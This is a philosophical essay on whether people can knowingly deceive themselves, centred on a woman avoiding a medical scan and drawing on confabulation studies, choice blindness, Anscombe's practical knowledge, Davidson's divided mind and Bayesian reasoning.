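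The unmarked clock may be a case of rational akrasia, because Williamson extends his result from knowledge to rational belief. If the woman looking at the clock can rationally believe that the hand is somewhere from 19 to 21, even though this belief is probably not rational on her evidence, then she has some reason to be akratic. In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013), Elga treats the example as a conflict between modesty about one's own rationality and a principle that ties a person's beliefs to her beliefs about what it is rational to believe, and he resolves it by amending the principle. Christensen goes further in *Epistemic Akrasia: No Apology Required* (2022), arguing that akratic beliefs are sometimes rational, and that when they are irrational, it is not simply because they are akratic.

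Some defend akrasia on the grounds that a person can reasonably expect her own beliefs to be more accurate than the ones it would be rational for her to have. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, now argues that this defence fails, though he still thinks that akrasia can be rational. Others question whether people can be rationally uncertain about what their evidence supports. *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* points out one reason for doubt, which is that if people can be rationally uncertain about this, it seems to follow that akrasia can be rational.

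Nora would be akratic if she met the knowledge requirement and still felt sure that she was well. But a defence of Sam would not help her, because his evidence does support Lucy's guilt and he is mistaken only about how good it is. Nora would be right that her evidence does not justify her confidence. Hardly anyone would call her rational, but people are often irrational. The dispute about Sam does not show whether anyone could remain in her state for long. She might find it easier not to think about how good her evidence is.

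### Knowing where not to look

Nora also avoids new evidence, which she could hardly do without some idea of where it might come from. She postpones the scan but not her haircut, and she closes pages about tumours but not pages about vitamins. She must be responding to some difference between what she avoids and what she doesn't.

In his *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* article *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) holds that a self-deceiver is "at some level aware" of information that would lead her to the correct belief. He describes a businesswoman who has seen her balance sheets and heard her customers complain. She wants her business to succeed, so she dwells on one good day of sales and takes out a loan, expecting profits. She also avoids her accountant. Some philosophers ask how she could know to avoid him unless she believed, at some level, that the business was about to fail.

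She could know to avoid him without believing that. She needs to know that the accountant could tell her how the business is doing, and to fear that the news might be bad. People who cover their eyes when the music changes in a horror film know enough to look away without knowing what is about to appear. The anxious desires that Barnes describes would be enough to make her avoid him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele also thinks that a mere suspicion can motivate a self-deceiver.

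Van Leeuwen's own claim is about information the self-deceiver already has. He compares the little evidence she attends to with a teaspoon, and the evidence she ignores with a mountain. Nora's symptoms and her doctor's advice could belong to her mountain, but the scan result could not, because there is no result yet. He counts avoidance as wilful ignorance rather than self-deception when the person does not yet have evidence that her comforting belief is false. If Nora had no symptoms and skipped a routine scan, he would call her wilfully ignorant. So avoiding the scan does not by itself show that she is aware of anything that would correct her belief.

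Her avoidance does show something about what she knows, provided that she is avoiding the scan for a reason. She must think that the scan could tell her something about her own health. If she thought it was for a research project and would tell her nothing about her health, she might still put it off, but not in order to go on believing that she is well. She must also think that the result could be bad, because if she were certain that it would be clear, she would have nothing to fear from it. But she need not think a bad result is likely. She could be 95 per cent confident that she is well and still fear a bad result enough to stay at home. She also need not know which disease the doctor has in mind, or what the scan would detect.

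This limits how successful her self-deception can be. If it made her completely certain that she was well, she would lose her reason for avoiding the scan, so as long as she avoids it for that reason, she must still have some doubt. Such doubt may explain why self-deceivers often seem uneasy, even if they don't secretly know the truth.

People can also avoid things without having a reason in mind. A dog that has had painful injections may refuse to walk down the vet's street, with no idea of what vets are for. If the word "scan" makes Nora's stomach turn and she changes the subject, she may not have considered what a scan would show. We could learn more from how she responds to new sources of the same news. If she happily watches hospital dramas, but stops meeting a friend who is a nurse and leaves her blood test results unopened, a dread of medical things would be a poor explanation of her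 behaviour. The main thing the friend, the results and the scan have in common is that she might learn something about her own health from them, and it is hard to see how she could avoid all three so consistently without some idea of this.

Nora could know all of this about the scan and still be wrong about why she has not had it. The clinic is on the other side of town, and she really has been busy at work.

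## Knowing one's own motives

When a friend asks Nora why she has not had the scan, she says that work has been busy. She means it, and the answer comes to her at once. But she is also afraid of the result, and that fear may have kept her from going.

Nora might be aware of what moved her, much as she is aware of being worried. Or she might have inferred it from the fact that busy people miss appointments and she has been busy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have believed that self-knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of other people's minds. If Nora has only inferred her motive, she knows it much as her friend might, and she can be wrong in the same way.

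Having a motive is also different from acting on it. Hubacher Haerle, in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, points out that in a detective story the gardener may have a motive for a murder that the butler committed. He holds that a person knows her motive for an act only if it helped cause the act and she is not right about this merely by luck. So Nora can know that she is afraid without knowing that fear is her motive.

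### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, they pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose a pair more often the further to the right it lay, with shares of 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from left to right, according to Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*.

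The interviewers then asked people to explain their choices. People cited qualities such as the fabric's knit and sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people explain their choices by considering what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did, rather than by looking back at how they chose. Someone explaining why she preferred a pair of stockings would therefore cite the quality of the fabric rather than the pair's place in a row, because only the fabric seems a plausible reason. On this view, people are sometimes right about themselves, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

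The stocking study does not establish all of this, because people might be aware of most of what influences them and still miss something as odd as position. A better test is to compare people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders, because people who could observe what influenced them ought to do better than someone who can only guess. Nisbett and Wilson had students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect.

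In another of their studies, which is closer to Nora's situation, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the man had affected their view of his accent. They thought disliking his accent had made them like him less. Nora could make a similar mistake by saying she closed a page on tumours because it was badly written, when it seemed badly written to her only because of what she read there.

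Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, and did not test whether people would do better if someone coached them in introspection or interrupted them while they were choosing.

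The position effect is not entirely secure. Nakajima and colleagues found a bias to the right in Japanese supermarkets, whereas an earlier study in Californian supermarkets had found a bias to the middle, and they describe one attempt to repeat the stocking result as mixed. They suspect the explanation is which hand people use. In an earlier experiment, researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each person's arms, supposedly for monitoring, so that people reached with the other. Right-hand users took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63 per cent from the leftmost. Which hand was free was a cause of what these people took, but it was not a motive for taking it.

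### Reasons for choosing the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which of the two faces was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Each person saw 15 pairs, and for three of them the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed about 13 per cent of these switches at the time, and only about a quarter even when switches they later said they had suspected were included. Most of those who missed a switch went on to explain why they preferred the face in front of them. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any.

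According to the BPS Research Digest, these explanations did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence from the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson told the Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed that people had missed the switch, and were not just afraid to say that something odd was going on. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method, which they call choice blindness, as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work.

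The man with the earrings was confabulating, which means giving a sincere but false explanation of his own behaviour. This doesn't mean that people confabulate when nobody has switched the card. He may have looked at the photograph in his hand and truthfully described what he liked about it, which is sensible if he trusted the experimenter. But the experiment does show that an explanation can come easily and feel right when it has nothing to do with the choice. So the ease with which Nora says that work has been busy is no evidence that work is the reason.

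In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the faces, but for some choices an interviewer helped people recall in detail how they had chosen, which Nisbett and Wilson had not tried. With this help, people detected about 80 per cent of the switches. This suggests that people often miss a switch because they paid little attention to how they chose, not because they have no access to the process. The result is weaker evidence that they knew why they had preferred a face, because someone who has spent several minutes recalling a face will notice when she is handed a different one, even if she is wrong about what drew her to it.

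### Were the shoppers wrong?

Philosophers have objected that these experiments test the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection misinterpret the stocking study because they confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might be aware of comparing the fabrics and settling on one pair, but unaware that the pair's position influenced the comparison. If introspection is only supposed to reveal the process, missing that influence does not count against it.

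A related reply is that the shoppers were giving reasons, not causes. "Why did you choose that pair?" can be a request to justify the choice, and better fabric would justify it. Hubacher Haerle thinks accepting this reply concedes too much. Someone who signs a petition out of admiration for its promoter may admit that admiration is a poor reason for signing. When she recognises her motive, she learns what moved her, even if it wouldn't justify signing. Nora can likewise justify her delay by pointing to her diary, though the diary may have played no part in causing it.

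In his own reply, *Scepticism About Self-Knowledge of Motives* (The Monist, 2025), he argues that the sceptics assume each action has only one true motive. They reason that if position caused the shopper's choice, her stated reason did not. But an action can have several causes. Position may have made the right-hand pair look nicer, and she may have chosen it for that reason. If so, her explanation was true, though incomplete, as all explanations are.

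Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments supports him. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Learning such pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. But if 10 per cent would have given the expected answer anyway, something else must have led them to it, and their mothers' use of the brand could plausibly be the reason. Even a student influenced by "ocean" and "moon" would hardly have answered Tide if she had never heard of it.

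This shows that the people in these experiments could have been right about their motives, but not that they were. Hubacher Haerle puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, because giving up knowledge of our motives would have serious consequences. For instance, if acting well depends on our motives, we could no longer tell whether we had done so. But these consequences do not make anyone's explanations more reliable, and by his own standard a person who is right only by luck does not know her motive. His argument is also weaker against choice blindness, where the stated reasons cannot have caused the choice. He replies that people rarely encounter such sleight of hand outside laboratories.

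In the thesis *Knowing our Reasons*, Keeling defends the much stronger claim that anyone who has a motivating reason is necessarily in a position to know that she has it. That would make motivating reasons luminous, in Williamson's sense. It might still not help Nora, because fear can make a person put something off without being a consideration on which she acts, just as tiredness can make her snap at her children without being her reason for doing so.

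### People who did know

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people can know their own motives. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they worked out by fitting computational models to the choices.

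The average correlation between the weights people reported giving to attributes and the weights they actually gave them was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.57 in a study of choices between films. About half the people in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. After reading a description of the studies of homes, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

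To test whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices, the researchers also showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for accurate estimates of the weights. The strangers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own, even though the choosers were not paid for accuracy. This is good evidence of privileged access, since the choosers seem to have known something that the strangers could not get from the same choices. If Nisbett and Wilson's theory were right, the two groups should have done about equally well.

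But choosing a home to rent is very different from avoiding a scan. The researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and gave them a list of attributes that might matter. Nora has no such list. Most people can easily admit that they care about kitchens, but fear is a less welcome explanation for Nora than work. Her sister might also judge her motives better than a paid stranger would. People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate, so Nora cannot rely on a sense that she knows herself well.

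This variation fits the conclusions of a recent review led by the psychologist Isabel Thielmann. Her team questioned 17 psychologists over several rounds to find out where they agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026). They concluded that self-knowledge is not a general skill. A person can judge her ability in mathematics accurately and have no idea how she will react when upset. They also agreed that self-knowledge can improve, for example through feedback or therapy, but that improving it is hard. Knowing one's weaknesses, they agreed, can be so distressing that people avoid information about themselves.

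The psychologists stressed that evidence is lacking in some areas, and motives are likely to be among the hardest to study. Researchers usually measure self-knowledge by comparing what people think of themselves with an outside standard, such as a test or the opinions of friends. A test can show whether Nora is good at mathematics, but there is no comparable test of why she stayed at home on Tuesday. Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices from each person to estimate their motives, but Nora has put off her scan only twice.

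### A smoker's mistake

If people often infer their motives, some cases of self-deception could simply be bad inferences. David Patten has proposed that self-deception is a faulty inference about one's own motives, and he applies this account to a smoker. A man might notice that he smokes after dinner and in company, reason that people generally do such things for pleasure, and conclude that he smokes because he enjoys it. In fact, he has not enjoyed a cigarette for years and smokes because he feels dreadful when he stops. He never knew the truth, so he has not hidden it from himself, and neither paradox arises.

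Nora's answer to her friend could be a mistake of the same kind. She knows that she has been busy and that busy people miss appointments, and she draws the obvious conclusion. She could do this without having noticed her fear and suppressed it.

A faulty inference about one's motives is not enough for self-deception, though, because the stocking shoppers may have made one too. They had nothing at stake, and it would be odd to call them self-deceived for overlooking the order of the stockings. The smoker seems different because he would like his explanation to be true. Enjoying cigarettes is a more flattering reason for smoking than needing them. For him to be self-deceived, that wish has to help explain why he drew his conclusion and looked no further. This brings the account close to Mele's view that self-deception is belief biased by desire.

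Patten's account also places the mistake in what a person believes about her motives, whereas Nora's most important belief is about her health. If every self-deceiver had to be wrong about her motives, knowing self-deception would be impossible by definition, as it is on Holton's view. But Nora could correctly conclude that she was avoiding the scan out of fear and still feel mistakenly sure that she was well. It seems better to treat faulty inferences about motives as one way people deceive themselves, perhaps a very common one.

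### Fear or a full diary

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain themselves accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Fear of bad news is a plausible cause of putting off a scan, so even on their theory Nora might give the right explanation. But a full diary is just as plausible. Davidson, quoted by Hubacher Haerle, observed that people are especially likely to be wrong about their reasons when they have two, "one of which pleases you and one which does not."

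To find out which it is, Nora needs a situation where the diary and the fear would lead her to do different things. Suppose the clinic offers her a cancelled appointment on her day off, and she hears herself say that she has to wait in for a parcel. Her work cannot explain that excuse. Or suppose the clinic postpones her appointment, and she feels relieved before she has thought about work. Her friend could have learned about the excuse, but Nora is much better placed to know about the relief.

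If Nora puts these things together and concludes that fear has been keeping her away, she is right and has good evidence. This is an inference, but people know a great deal by inference, including many of other people's motives. So people could know their own motives even if they never observe them. Nisbett and Wilson complained that people rely on general theories about what makes people act, and are right only when the theory happens to fit. Nora would instead be relying on what she did and felt when work was not in the way.

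The condition on motive requires her to know only that fear helps to explain why she avoids what might change her mind. She can know that and still admit that she has also been busy. Perhaps work kept her away the first time and fear the second. But if work would have kept her away both times however she felt, her fear would still be real but, like the gardener's motive, might have had nothing to do with what happened.

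Suppose instead that she only suspects she is putting the scan off because she is scared. She happens to be right, but that is not enough to meet the knowledge requirement. Many people who really have been too busy would suspect the same thing. If suspicion were enough, a woman who always suspected herself of the worst motives would meet the requirement whenever she happened to be right.

No sharp line separates suspecting from knowing. The thesis *Action, Motive, and Self-Knowledge* describes coming to know one's motives as a process that starts from ignorance or uncertainty, and Nora may be partway through it. She could even know her motive while believing that she only suspects it, like a nervous pupil who has learned all the dates but thinks she is guessing. This is possible if the KK principle is false. Her "maybe I'm just scared", after the call about the cancelled appointment, might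 be a timid way of putting something she knows.

But she can also stop at a suspicion on purpose. To go further, she would only have to ask herself whether she would go for the scan if she had tomorrow off, and she can easily avoid that question. She might then be more to blame for her ignorance than someone who had never wondered, but she still would not know why she was putting off the scan.

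## Knowing that one is deceiving oneself

Even if Nora only suspects that fear is keeping her from the scan, it may seem that she must know what she is doing about it. People are often unsure why they are doing something, but much less often unsure what they are doing. A man going through his coat pockets can say at once that he is looking for his keys, while his wife has to work it out by watching him.

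In her book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people always know what they are intentionally doing. This is practical knowledge, which people have without observing themselves or inferring anything from evidence. Her test for an intentional action is whether the question "Why?", asked in order to learn the person's reasons, applies to it. If the man's wife asks why he is waking the baby, he can reject the question by truthfully saying he didn't know he was. Going through his pockets and waking the baby may be the same event, but he is doing it intentionally only under the first description.

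If Anscombe is right, anyone who deceives herself intentionally knows that she is doing it. But self-deceivers usually deny it, and they don't seem to be lying.

### Gil and the gardener

Marcus, in *Reconciling Practical Knowledge with Self-Deception*, defends Anscombe's thesis against what he calls self-deceptive actions, which people perform intentionally but deny performing, without lying. In his main example, Gil and his wife, Maya, dislike gardening, so they hire a landscaper, Johnny, to clear their overgrown garden. When Gil notices that Maya and Johnny have become friends, he says it is foolish to pay for work he could do himself, and lets Johnny go. Gil keeps gardening despite injuries and poor results until he hears that Johnny now manages the garden centre at a local hardware shop. He then agrees to hire another landscaper and, though he has never been keen on errands, keeps offering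 to go to that shop for Maya. He stops offering when Johnny moves to another city.

Maya accuses Gil of deliberately keeping her from seeing Johnny. He denies it, saying that he had wanted a hobby and that she was always complaining that he never helped with the shopping. Marcus asks us to suppose that Gil is not lying, but that he did all this in order to keep the two apart. Cases like this make it hard to accept all three of these claims:

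1. Nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it.
2. Self-deceptive actions are intentional.
3. People who deceive themselves about one of their own actions are unaware that they are performing it.

The claims are inconsistent, so at least one is false. Anscombe's critics can reject the first. One could also reject the second and say that Gil did not keep Maya and Johnny apart intentionally. Marcus finds this implausible, because what people do unintentionally is usually a by-product of something else, as waking the baby was, whereas Gil gardened precisely to keep Maya and Johnny apart.

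Marcus contrasts Gil with a member of a hiring committee who has an unconscious bias against women in logic. Much of what this man does may help keep a woman from getting the job, but that is not his aim. He can honestly deny it, and proof of his bias could come as a revelation to him. Marcus thinks Gil's denial is neither a lie nor honest.

Marcus therefore rejects the third claim. He argues that a person who does one thing in order to achieve another must see the first as a way of achieving the second, and act for that reason. Gil gives up gardening once it stops keeping Maya and Johnny apart, and takes up errands once they start to. Marcus thinks Gil could hardly adjust his behaviour like this without understanding what he was trying to achieve. But Marcus admits that some philosophers dispute the premise, that he has not ruled out competing explanations, and that the argument might show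 only that Gil believes he is keeping them apart, not that he knows it.

### Knowing what one cannot say

Anscombe describes practical knowledge as an ability to say what one is doing without relying on observation or evidence. Gil cannot say that he is keeping Maya and Johnny apart, so he may seem to lack this knowledge. Marcus replies that people sometimes have abilities they cannot use. A man who can juggle six flaming torches will fail if he is drunk or if someone keeps shooting rubber bands at his face, but these conditions only mask his ability and do not remove it.

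To admit what he is doing, Gil would have to face his insecurity about Maya and his fear that she will leave him. That is painful, so he stops thinking about it. Marcus argues that Gil still knows what he is doing, because people know many things that they are not thinking about. Gil can also believe that he is not keeping the two apart, since a person can hold contradictory beliefs unless both are clearly in mind.

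Someone might object that Gil must also be masking his knowledge on purpose, because he would have to give up his plan if he admitted it to himself. Marcus is willing to accept this. Gil would then know that he was masking his knowledge, and that knowledge could be masked too. This is consistent, but it makes Marcus's view hard to test, because no sincere denial by Gil would count against it.

It is also unclear whether masked knowledge is really knowledge. Suppose a man absent-mindedly drives to his sister's old flat, although she moved last year. We would still say he knows where she lives, because he would give the right address if anyone asked. But Gil gives the wrong answer when Maya asks him what he is doing, so he is more like the drunk juggler, who fails when he tries. We could test whether the juggler has the ability by waiting until he is sober and seeing whether he can juggle without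 more practice.

We could likewise wait until the truth no longer hurts Gil. Suppose ten years later, after a friendly divorce, somebody mentions Johnny. If Gil says straight away that he had been keeping the two apart, he may have known it all along. If he has to work it out from the gardening and the errands, as Maya did, he probably did not. Marcus thinks that people who recover from self-deception often feel that they are discovering something they already knew. He also points out that we expect Gil to be able to confirm Maya's accusation himself, not just agree that her evidence is good.

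But a feeling of having known all along is weak evidence. In the choice blindness experiments, people easily explained choices they had never made. Gil might similarly come to accept Maya's account and then sincerely "remember" having known it at the time.

If masked knowledge is knowledge, it offers a way out of the dynamic paradox, since a plan might well fool someone who knows of it but never thinks about it. But when most people ask whether anyone can deceive herself knowingly, they have in mind someone who could admit, at least to herself, what she was doing. Gil can't do that while his knowledge is masked, so he can't reconsider his plan either.

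### From the garden to the scan

Unlike Gil, who is wrong about his own actions, Nora is wrong about her health if she is ill. Marcus's argument does not show that she secretly knows she is ill, because being ill is not something she does, and she has no practical knowledge of it. He suggests that people may have similar masked knowledge of their own emotions and beliefs, but admits that he has not argued for this. A tumour is not an emotion or a belief, and even Nora's doctor cannot tell whether she has one without the scan.

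The argument does apply to her tactic, because avoiding the scan is something she does. Suppose she is avoiding it in order to go on feeling sure that she is well. By Anscombe's thesis, she knows that she is avoiding it for this reason. When she tells her friend that work has been busy, she is in Gil's position, and the pain of admitting her fear keeps her from saying what she knows. She could then know what she was doing to herself without knowing whether she was ill, though her knowledge of what she was doing would be masked.

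However, Nora may not be trying to stay sure of anything. Marcus describes someone who plays loud music because only the vibrations will shake a bomb off the bathroom sink and into a full bath. He knows that he is annoying the neighbours, but he is not annoying them intentionally. Similarly, Nora might close the grim pages just to spare herself an anxious evening, and become overconfident as a side effect. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, holds that self-deceivers act intentionally, but without intending to deceive themselves. If that is true of Nora, her practical knowledge covers closing the pages and keeping calm, but not misleading herself. She could still find out that she was misleading herself, but only as anyone else could, by noticing which pages she finishes and thinking about what she has missed.

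We might be able to tell what she wants from what would satisfy her. If she only wants a calm evening, a good film should satisfy her as much as an article on vitamin deficiency would. If she leaves the film halfway through to look for another article that explains her symptoms away, she probably wants to be reassured about her health.

### Who built the wall?

Other philosophers explain how self-deception can be intentional by dividing the mind. Davidson's *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) starts from the idea that in many cases of irrationality, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. For example, a young man's strong wish for well-shaped calves causes him to believe he has them, though the wish is no reason to think the belief true.

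Davidson points out that it isn't puzzling for one person's wish to cause another person's action without being a reason for it. Suppose I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there, and you come in to see it. My wish caused your visit, but it was not your reason for coming, and you may not have known about it. If a mind has parts that are separate enough, a wish in one part could affect a belief in another in much the same way.

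In self-deception, the division separates beliefs that the person could not both keep if she considered them together. For Davidson it is only a boundary between attitudes, and the parts need not be agents with plans of their own. Nora's thought that her symptoms are a bad sign might be on one side, along with any intention to mislead herself, and her confidence that she is well would be on the other. All of these attitudes would be Nora's, so if the thought about her symptoms amounts to knowledge, she has that knowledge even though she cannot use it to correct her confidence.

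Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, objects that this only moves the dynamic paradox. Davidson describes drawing the boundary as the irrational step, so if Nora is responsible for her self-deception, it seems she has to draw the boundary herself. But it is hard to see how she could put it in the right place without knowing what she wanted to hide. If it simply appeared there, she did not deceive herself on purpose.

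A defender of Davidson could answer that people often have such divisions without creating them. A woman may know that her passport expires in March and that she is flying in April, but not put the two together until she reaches the airport. She would see the problem, though, as soon as anyone mentioned both dates. Nora thinks about her symptoms every evening, so something more than ordinary forgetfulness must be keeping her from connecting them with what she believes about her health.

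Davidson does not think that irrational people are always unaware of their motives. He doubts that a man who "forgets" it is Thursday, to get out of a disagreeable engagement, could be aware of what he is doing. But he sees no logical difficulty in the young man's knowing that he believes he has fine calves only because he wants to believe it. Nora might know the same about her belief that she is well, and she would then need no boundary to hide her motive from her. Even if there is no logical difficulty, though, people may be unable to keep up such a belief.

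Some philosophers divide the mind more deeply. Lockie (2003), in *Depth psychology and self-deception*, argues that no account of self-deception can succeed unless it includes an unconscious whose parts have their own agency. Such a part of Nora could know that the scan might bring bad news and keep her away from it without her knowing why. This is no more paradoxical than a sister hiding the hospital's letters from her.

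But then Nora hardly seems to be deceiving herself. Gibson cites Johnston's *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* for the worry that such accounts make it hard to hold self-deceivers responsible. Neil Levy, whom Gibson quotes, explains why. If the deceived part is the conscious person, she is a victim, and no more to blame than someone whose sister hides her post. Levy does not accept this as an objection, because he doubts that self-deceivers are generally responsible. Krstić objects instead that when one part of a mind deceives another, the self is not deceiving itself. A similar point applies to the knowledge requirement. Nora does not know what is in a letter just because her sister has read it, and it is not obvious why she should know something just because a hidden part of her does. This is less of a problem for Davidson, whose boundary does not create a second knower.

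### Strategies outside awareness

Gil may not have needed to know what he was doing in order to change course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent, controversial psychological research suggesting that people can pursue goals unconsciously and still adapt to new circumstances. Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett use such findings to argue that self-deceivers follow flexible, unconscious strategies that rely on some grasp of the truth. Doody doubts the research shows that self-deception works this way.

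If Funkhouser and Barrett are right, an unconscious process could have registered where Johnny was working and prompted first the gardening and then the errands, an explanation that Marcus did not rule out. Marcus can reply that keeping the couple apart was really Gil's aim, as it was not the committee member's. But if flexible behaviour can come from an unconscious process, Gil's flexibility doesn't show which of the two men he resembles. That would depend on whether he could later recognise the aim as his own without inferring it, which we have seen is hard to establish.

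Nora cannot be steering around the truth about her illness, because she has never known it. At most she has some information about where bad news might come from, and whether that counts as knowledge might depend on what else she can do with it. If the thought that the scan could go badly also made her hesitate to book an expensive holiday, or prompted her to tell her brother where she keeps her will, it would be natural to say that she knew it could. But if the information only turned her away from clinics, it would be more like whatever keeps her from bumping into people on a crowded pavement, guiding her behaviour without her being able to say what it was.

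### Leaving the matter alone

Gibson proposes that failing to act is one way of deceiving oneself, and that many people deceive themselves this way. A comforting belief first forms without any intention, perhaps through a quick and careless inference. The person then leaves it alone because she would like it to be true. She is self-deceived if she intentionally fails to seek or appreciate available evidence against the belief, for reasons that come ultimately from that wish, and this allows the belief to persist.

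In one of Gibson's examples, a woman with a disease takes a test that often misses it the first time, although repeat tests are reliable. The result is negative, so she concludes that she is healthy. At this point she is only misinformed, but if she then avoids finding out how reliable the test is because she prefers the answer she has, she is deceiving herself. Nora could similarly have come across a reassuring page by chance, believed it, and looked no further.

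If Anscombe's thesis covers omissions as well as actions, Nora knows that she is leaving the matter alone. But she need not know that she is deceiving herself by doing so, and Gibson wants an account that allows for this. We don't usually blame people for failing to do something they didn't know they could do. If a man on a park bench doesn't know there is a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, he isn't responsible for failing to pull it. Gibson thinks self-deceivers lack this excuse because they ought to have looked into the matter. This may explain why Nora is to blame, but it doesn't show that she knew she was deceiving herself, since people can also be to blame for what they should have known.

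Gibson's condition also depends on what evidence there is to find. Two women might have the same vague symptoms, reading habits and excuses, but a scan would reveal a tumour in only one of them. Gibson allows that such a difference can make one person self-deceived and another with the same beliefs at most a wishful thinker. If so, Nora cannot be sure whether she is deceiving herself until she has the scan. She could still know that she is avoiding it, and why, just as the car dealer knew that he had hidden the service record without knowing whether he had sold a bad car.

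It is less clear that the omission has to be intentional. Gibson describes the self-deceiver as carried along by the "pleasant inertia" of her current state, but someone who is merely carried along may never have decided to leave anything alone. Nora also does more than leave things alone, since she closes pages and makes excuses.

Rosu (2026), in *Agency After the Fact*, also argues that accounts based on intention credit self-deceivers with too much strategy. On Rosu's view, a self-deceiver's agency lies in how she reassesses her beliefs and uses them to explain things. This fits Nora's answer to her friend rather well. Her saying that work has been busy may be part of the self-deception, and not just a mistaken report of what she did earlier.

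### Mistaking it for honesty

On the accounts of a divided or unconscious mind, the self-deceiver is unaware of part of the deception. In *Self-awareness and self-deception*, Jordan (2017) denies that self-deception requires this. Jordan holds that the self-deceiver is somehow aware that she is deceiving herself, but misrepresents this to herself as a sincere commitment to the truth. Jordan regards this tension as part of what self-deception is like, and develops a theory of self-consciousness to explain how one person can be in both states.

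The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jordan's later work to show that self-deception often seems to happen in an instant. For example, a philosopher may convince herself that her article is excellent even as she reads accurate criticisms of it in a rejection letter. The encyclopedia also lists Jordan among those who think that self-deception produces something other than belief, in Jordan's case a misrepresentation. If that is right, the philosopher only has to take herself to be judging her article honestly, without carrying out a secret plan to make herself believe something.

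In Nora's case, this would mean that she is aware that she is fooling herself as she reads yet another page about vitamin deficiency, but thinks of it as careful research. Nora herself is aware of it, not some hidden part of her. But she may not know it, because people can be aware of something without knowing what it is. A woman who sees her old teacher on a train and takes him for a stranger does not know that her teacher is on the train. If Nora is aware of her self-deception only in this way, she does not know that she is deceiving herself.

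Jordan seems to mean more than this, since the self-deceiver is supposed to be aware of her self-deception as self-deception. But that is like the woman recognising the teacher, and it is hard to see how she could recognise him and still take him for a stranger.

There may be states between knowing that one is deceiving oneself and not knowing it. A man arguing with his wife about the quickest route to the airport may be dimly aware that he only wants to win, while telling himself that he is trying to get them there on time. If she says so, he goes red before he denies it. Nora might similarly wince if her friend remarked that she reads only the cheerful pages. The wince could mean that she recognised herself in the remark, or only that she thought it unkind.

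## Whether a tactic works on someone who knows she is using it

Suppose Nora admits that her friend is right and that she reads only the cheerful pages. According to the dynamic paradox, her reading can then no longer mislead her. Whether this is true depends on how much a reassuring page changes her mind and how much she allows for having picked it. Probability theory gives an exact answer for an ideally rational reader, but Nora may not be one.

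### What she can expect from her reading

A Bayesian reasoner revises her credences by Bayes' rule, under which evidence supports a claim only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose Nora reasons this way, has a credence of 0.5 that she is well, and is about to have a blood test. The test comes back clear for 90 per cent of people who are well and 30 per cent of people who are ill. Among 100 women in her position, 45 of the 50 who are well and 15 of the 50 who are ill would get a clear result. So 45 of the 60 women with clear results are well, and a clear result would raise Nora's credence to 0.75. Only 5 of the 40 women with bad results are well, so a bad result would lower it to 0.125.

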